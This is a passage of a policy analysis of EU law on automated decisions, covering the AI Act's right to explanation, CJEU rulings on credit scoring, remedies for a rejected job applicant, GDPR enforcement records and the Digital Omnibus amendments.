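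The first came in December 2023 and concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it told her only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation from either company, since the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could deny deciding anything.

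De Gregorio and Demková doubt that the SCHUFA ruling offers much guidance beyond credit, because the GDPR's recitals already name automatic loan refusals as an example. But the passage they quote also names online recruitment without human intervention, so it is reasonable to expect the same approach when an employer relies heavily on a vendor's score.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula alone is not sufficient. If a company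 claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* describes how Austrian regulators had already issued orders to disclose which inputs a score used, how each affected it and why a particular person received that score. According to the same analysis, the main limit of the GDPR rules is that organisations have no duty to provide human review or a way to contest a decision that is not solely automated.

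Article 86 of the AI Act is most useful for those partly automated decisions, because it applies even if a person took the final decision. Soon after Parliament approved the Act, AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed the new right but questioned its practical impact. The Court's rulings strengthen this doubt, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the more decisions count as solely automated under the GDPR, the fewer it covers.

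### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that in 2028 a woman applies for a job at the private warehouse firm from the earlier examples. The firm's new screening software ranks her near the bottom, and a recruiter rejects everyone below a cut-off. The firm is required to have told her that it uses AI.

She can ask for an explanation under Article 86 because recruitment software is in Annex III, losing a job opportunity is a significant effect, and she believes the software discriminated against her. In Austria she could start with the Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on Article 86 that includes an information sheet for consumers. From a good answer she would learn, for instance, that the recruiter looked only at the top thirty candidates and that a three-year gap in her employment lowered her rank. Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, so the firm does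 not have to look at her application again.

She can also request her data under the GDPR, and the firm normally has a month to reply. If the recruiter simply applied the cut-off, the rejection was probably an automated decision, and she can ask for human review and contest the result. In cases involving exam monitoring in Portugal and jobseekers in Austria, the Future of Privacy Forum found that giving a person the final say did not necessarily stop a decision from counting as automated. That person also needed instructions or training on when to depart from the software's recommendation. But if the recruiter read her application properly and still rejected her, she has no right to a further human review.

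She could then complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate the software and order the firm or the vendor to correct a breach. It cannot award her the job or any money, and the Act does not require it to tell her what it found. She could also complain to the data protection authority, which must tell her the outcome, although such authorities are often slow. She can challenge its decision in court, and the EU Court held in December 2023 that judges must be able to review such decisions in full. Authorities still have considerable freedom in how they respond. Picart-Cartron reports that France's highest administrative court has upheld the French regulator's discretion even over complaints about real violations.

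An equality body may be more useful to her. Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination see documents kept under the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The equality body could see technical documentation that the applicant could not. It would find no fundamental rights impact assessment, because the firm does not have to carry one out.

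She has to rely on other laws for compensation. Picart-Cartron points out that the AI Act provides no independent basis for a damages claim. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she would have to show that the firm broke the GDPR and that this caused her damage. It will be hard to prove that she would otherwise have got the job.

Under discrimination law, once a woman rejected for a job establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But finding those facts is difficult. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take a refusal to give any information into account. An explanation under Article 86 could supply some of the missing facts. If it shows that the software penalises career breaks, for example, she may be able to argue that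 the software puts women at a disadvantage.

If the software ranked her low because it misread the layout of her CV, discrimination law will probably not help. She could have the error corrected under the GDPR, but by then the firm may have filled the job. A collective action under Article 110 of the AI Act is also unlikely, because a job applicant is probably not acting as a consumer. A non-profit organisation could represent her under Article 80 of the GDPR, but this has been rare in some countries. Picart-Cartron counts only two collective actions over data protection in France, both from 2019 and with no public news since.

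### Whether existing law is enough

In Recital 170 of the AI Act, the legislators respond to these gaps by stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. De Gregorio and Demková report that the negotiators dropped Parliament's proposed court remedy on similar grounds. The argument has some merit, because the GDPR, discrimination law and the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an employer uses AI. People can also pursue a GDPR complaint and a lawsuit at the same time, as the Court ruled in January 2023, and Picart-Cartron expects this to hold for complaints under the AI Act too.

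However, the Commission had been less confident in September 2022, when it proposed the AI Liability Directive. It argued that national liability rules, especially those based on fault, were unsuited to claims over damage caused by AI. Someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to show who was at fault or how that fault caused the harm. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

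Recital 170 dates from 2024, when the proposed AI Liability Directive was still pending. That year, De Gregorio and Demková thought that if private companies' use of AI harmed health, safety or other interests, the only redress would probably be damages under that directive together with the new Product Liability Directive. Of the two, only the Product Liability Directive exists today.

Picart-Cartron goes further and treats product liability as the only option left for people who cannot rely on the GDPR, but those people can still bring national fault-based claims, just without the help with proof. Product liability is also a poor substitute. The new directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or a lost salary does not trigger liability by itself, so the directive offers the warehouse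 applicant nothing. Someone who suffers a covered harm must still prove a defect, and the producer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Picart-Cartron considers this defence a serious weakness for products that keep changing after their sale.

Recital 170 is right that remedies exist, but its claim that they are effective is much less convincing. In 2022 the Court ruled out self-learning AI for screening airline passengers, partly because people might be unable to understand why a program had flagged them and so lose their right to an effective remedy. No comparable ruling stops an employer from using such a system to rank job applicants.

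### What applies in December 2026

The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but people can complain only about breaches of rules already in force, which include the Act's bans. A job applicant whose interviewer used emotion-recognition software could complain now, since the Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering recruitment in its guidelines. Collective actions under Article 110 have been possible since 27 July 2026, with the same limit.

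artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the amendment did not change that. But the right covers only decisions involving high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists recruitment software, but a deployer could reply, with good reason, that the classification rules do not yet apply. The right is therefore probably unusable for another year.

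Many people will wait longer, because the exemption for systems already on the market frees deployers as well as providers from nearly the whole Act, including Article 86. If the warehouse firm's software were exempt, the firm would owe the applicant no explanation under the Act.

Until then, someone rejected by an AI system has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law. The GDPR's rights to access, complain, sue and claim compensation apply today. According to White & Case, the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, which would narrow the right of access, were still under negotiation in August 2026.

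## How the AI Act relates to the GDPR

In Access Now's press release on the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, Massé drew one lesson from the GDPR: "the enforcement chapter of this future regulation will matter a lot". She had already spent years warning that the authorities were failing to enforce the GDPR, which she and her co-authors had just held up as a model.

### Massé's record on GDPR enforcement

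For the GDPR's second anniversary in 2020, Access Now reported that data protection authorities had received 144,376 complaints in the law's first year but had imposed only 231 fines and other sanctions by March 2020. This comparison exaggerates how weak enforcement was, because an authority can resolve a complaint without punishing anyone. But Massé warned that an unenforced law risked being "as useful as a chocolate teapot", and only nine of 30 authorities were happy with their resources.

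A year later, the number of sanctions had reached 593. Access Now's *GDPR: Three years in* blamed procedure as well as money. Authorities reported that their national rules clashed, cooperation took too long, and they struggled to establish who was in charge of a case.

*Four Years Under the EU GDPR* (Massé, 2022) traced many delays to the GDPR's "one-stop shop". Someone in Austria can complain to the Austrian authority about a company based in Dublin, but the Irish authority leads the case. Since Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and most of Google's European business are registered in Ireland, the Irish authority leads most of the prominent cases. Massé wrote that it regularly involved its counterparts too late or too little. By June 2022, the authorities had resolved none of the approximately 50 cross-border cases that the privacy group noyb had filed.

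The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* counted 159 enforcement measures in EU-level GDPR cases by late 2022, 64% of them only reprimands, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against 'Big Tech', says Irish association*. The data protection authorities' combined budget that year was about €327 million.

By May 2023 the authorities had issued 1,641 fines worth €2.79 billion, though a single penalty against Amazon made up more than a quarter of the total. In *Five Years Under the EU GDPR*, Massé (2023) thought that big companies could absorb such costs and carry on. She wrote that some estimated how likely they were to be fined for breaking each obligation and ignored those that seemed safe to break. She called this a "risk-based approach" to compliance and cited the 2021 essay on AI in a footnote. By May 2025 fines had reached about €6.2 billion, according to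 EPIC, a US privacy organisation, but a higher total does not show that cases move faster.

In 2022 Massé warned that reopening the GDPR could weaken people's protections, and she asked for a separate law on procedure instead. The Commission proposed one on 4 July 2023. The proposal clarified how authorities should cooperate but limited complainants' role in their own cases. In Access Now's *European Commission Plan To Improve GDPR Enforcement Will Limit People's Access To Justice*, Massé called for clear deadlines and a guarantee that authorities would hear complainants. She also described the GDPR as part of the foundation for the AI Act.

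Parliament and the Council adopted the procedural law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, on 26 November 2025, as Pingen (2026) reports in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. An authority must normally finish an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Massé had asked for a draft decision within eight months. Complainants did gain a right to comment before an authority rejects their complaint.

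The new rules cover only cases that start after 2 April 2027. They also exclude purely domestic cases, according to *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson. Massé's first recommendation in 2023 was to include domestic cases, because having two procedures for one EU law could leave people with unequal remedies.

### A poorly enforced model

This record complicates the 2021 essay's argument. If companies choose which GDPR duties to meet by estimating the chance of a fine, the GDPR works in practice much like the risk-based law the essay opposed, except that companies set the thresholds themselves.

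Massé's answer was that the GDPR was a good law with poor enforcement, which is partly right. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle complaints, so noyb could show that they had not done so, and people who reached the EU Court won important rulings on automated decisions. The AI Act does not entitle complainants to an answer, so equally poor enforcement would be harder to detect. But the one-stop shop is part of the GDPR's text, so the failures Massé described were partly due to the law itself.

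A legal duty to fund authorities does not guarantee that they get enough money. Article 52 of the GDPR already requires governments to give their data protection authorities the resources they need, yet most of these authorities said in 2020 that they had too little. Article 70 of the AI Act imposes a similar duty and adds that governments must report on their authorities' resources every two years. In 2020, Access Now wanted a tougher remedy, with the Commission starting infringement proceedings against governments that underfunded their data protection authorities.

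### Who supervises AI systems

In its August 2021 submission, Access Now supported making data protection authorities the national AI supervisors because they already dealt with AI and knew how to assess risks to rights. Most high-risk systems would also process personal data and so come under their supervision. Access Now feared that a new set of supervisors with overlapping powers would cause confusion and weaken the existing authorities. It therefore wanted the Act to define each body's role and to create a European AI board that could act independently of the Commission.

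The obvious objection was the extra workload. On the day Access Now published the February essay, MLex's *New AI rules in Europe threaten yet more work* (2021) predicted that AI would burden authorities already struggling with the GDPR. Access Now's own figures on resources support that concern. Giving these authorities another large task would have made sense only with much more funding.

Under Article 2(7) of the adopted Act, data protection law continues to apply whenever an AI system processes personal data, with two exceptions, for sandboxes and for bias testing. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), speaking as European Data Protection Supervisor, told members of the European Parliament that data protection authorities therefore keep all their investigative powers over AI, including over systems that are not high-risk.

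Article 74(8) of the AI Act provides for data protection authorities to supervise high-risk AI systems only in policing, migration and border control, justice and elections. Even there, a government may appoint another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The table shows who supervises some typical high-risk systems.

| System | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor for personal data |
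|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Data protection authority, or a body of equal independence | Data protection authority |
| A private bank's credit scoring | Normally the financial supervisor | Data protection authority |
| A welfare office's benefit checks | Authority chosen by the government | Data protection authority |
| A warehouse firm's recruitment software | Authority chosen by the government | Data protection authority |
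| Recruitment software used by an EU agency | European Data Protection Supervisor | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Wiewiórowski told the members in March 2026 that several governments had given data protection authorities a role under the Act, while others had treated oversight mainly as market supervision. Denmark divided the work in 2025 among its digital government agency, its data protection authority and its courts administration. Italy gave the main supervisory role to its national cybersecurity agency and left its data protection authority with its existing powers.

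Where a data protection authority is not also the market surveillance authority, it has the same access to companies' documents under Article 77 as equality bodies. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has violated rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. This could help an equality body that suspects recruitment software of discrimination, because documents alone may not reveal how the software treats different groups. The 2026 amendment requires these bodies to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which gives companies a single point of contact but makes the bodies' access depend on how quickly that authority acts.

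The same amendment made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those embedded in very large online platforms (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, such as policing and border control. Under the GDPR, the location of a company's headquarters determines which authority leads its case, a problem that central supervision avoids. Central supervision also gives more power to the Commission, whose dominant role on the planned AI board had worried Access Now in 2021.

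Access Now also wanted companies to comply with the GDPR before they could sell a high-risk system in the EU. The Act only requires the provider to state in its declaration of conformity, under Annex V, that a system processing personal data complies with data protection law. No data protection authority has to check that statement before the sale. A full check then would have been difficult, because a provider often cannot know whether each customer will have a lawful reason to use the data. An authority could still have examined the system's design, such as whether it collects more data than it needs.

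### Personal data in sandboxes and bias tests

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The 2021 draft let companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Access Now was wary of any such reuse and asked lawmakers to remove crime-fighting from the purposes for which data could be reused. It also wanted authorities to publish every application to join a sandbox and to receive extra staff to supervise the sandboxes.

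Article 59 of the adopted Act still allows personal data to be reused in sandboxes. It adds energy, transport and public administration to the draft's purposes of public safety, health and the environment. A vendor could therefore use old benefit claims to develop software for the welfare office, provided it showed that anonymous or artificial data would not work, kept the claims in an isolated environment and deleted them afterwards. It could not use the test to make decisions about the claimants. Data can still be reused to fight crime where a specific EU or national law authorises it. The draft already required a basis in law, so Access Now gained little on this point. The 2026 amendment gave governments until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes.

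The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. But a company can't check whether its recruitment software marks down Roma applicants without knowing which applicants are Roma. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

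The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The Commission had proposed allowing the processing whenever it was "necessary", but Parliament and the member states restored the stricter standard. More companies may hold sensitive data as a result, and a leak could harm the people the bias tests are meant to protect. Without the data, though, discrimination may go unnoticed.

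### The proposal to amend the GDPR

A separate proposal, also known as the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR itself. The Commission published it with the AI amendment on 19 November 2025. According to Rijo, its main changes would be that:

- information would count as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person;
- companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" when they develop and operate AI, under a new Article 88c;
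- AI developers could have some leftover sensitive data in their training sets;
- organisations could refuse, or charge for, requests for access to data that they judge abusive;
- organisations would report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

Member states resisted much of this at first. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed Article 88c. But on 21 October they agreed a position that contains a version of the rule, now numbered 88bis. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports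 that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

Supporters argue that companies need simpler rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the changes would cut compliance costs and help innovation. The Commission estimated that the wider package, including the AI amendment, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

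*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises the data protection authorities' joint opinion of February 2026, in which they see no need for a special rule on legitimate interest. They had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases. A supporter of the rule could reply that a clear rule would save companies from arguing the point in 27 countries.

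noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* makes the strongest attack. It argues that the new rule would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, even decades-old chats by people who were never customers of an AI company. Rudl's account is less drastic: companies would still need a legitimate interest under Article 6, and people would keep their right to object. For noyb, those safeguards add nothing because they apply to other data processing too. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a more cautious claim, which is easier to defend. It warns that a specific rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable.

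According to a European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, other parts of the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. If employers can more easily reject such requests as abusive, workers will find it harder to learn how software manages them.

In 2022, Massé predicted that changing the GDPR's content was unlikely to fix its enforcement. Critics of strict regulation have since made a similar argument. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that amending the text without reforming enforcement will achieve less than supporters of the amendments hope. Massé now works for the Commission, and her 2022 prediction does not show what she thinks of its proposal.

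### Overlap, poor fit and delay

The first argument against relying on both laws is that they duplicate work. Once the high-risk rules apply, a bank that scores borrowers will have to answer to two supervisors and carry out two impact assessments, although it can reuse material between them. A single fault could also require two reports. If recruitment software exposed applicants' health records and wrongly rejected disabled people, the employer would normally have 72 hours to report the data breach, and the software's provider would generally have up to 15 days to report the discrimination as a serious incident under the AI Act. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the laws fit together, which could reduce uncertainty but could not remove any of these duties.

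Another objection is that the GDPR is poorly suited to some kinds of AI. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) argues that the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or impossible to apply to generative AI. A bank can correct a wrong address in its records, but a language model has no such record to correct because training spreads what it learns across billions of numerical values. A developer may be able to block a false statement about someone, but removing that person's influence from the model could require expensive retraining.

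This is a serious problem for an AI law modelled entirely on the GDPR, but it matters less for the systems that most concerned Massé and her co-authors. Credit scoring and recruitment software usually use records about an identifiable person, and the rights to see and correct those records work reasonably well there.

The complaint about delay concerns enforcement more than the rights themselves. *AI at risk in the EU* compares Meta's plans to train AI on users' public posts in the UK and the EU, which have broadly the same data protection law. Meta paused both plans in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns. In September 2024 it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, but it did not start in the EU until May 2025, after the European Data Protection Board had issued an opinion that national authorities then had to apply. The article also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that Italy's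 authority moved to ban while others only opened investigations.

The comparison suggests that slow coordination delayed Meta by several months, but it covers one company and does not measure what Europeans lost by waiting. The UK regulator left Meta responsible for showing that it complied with the law and did not formally approve its plan, although the article implies that it did. Faster EU procedures could have given Meta an earlier decision, but they might also have led to a refusal.
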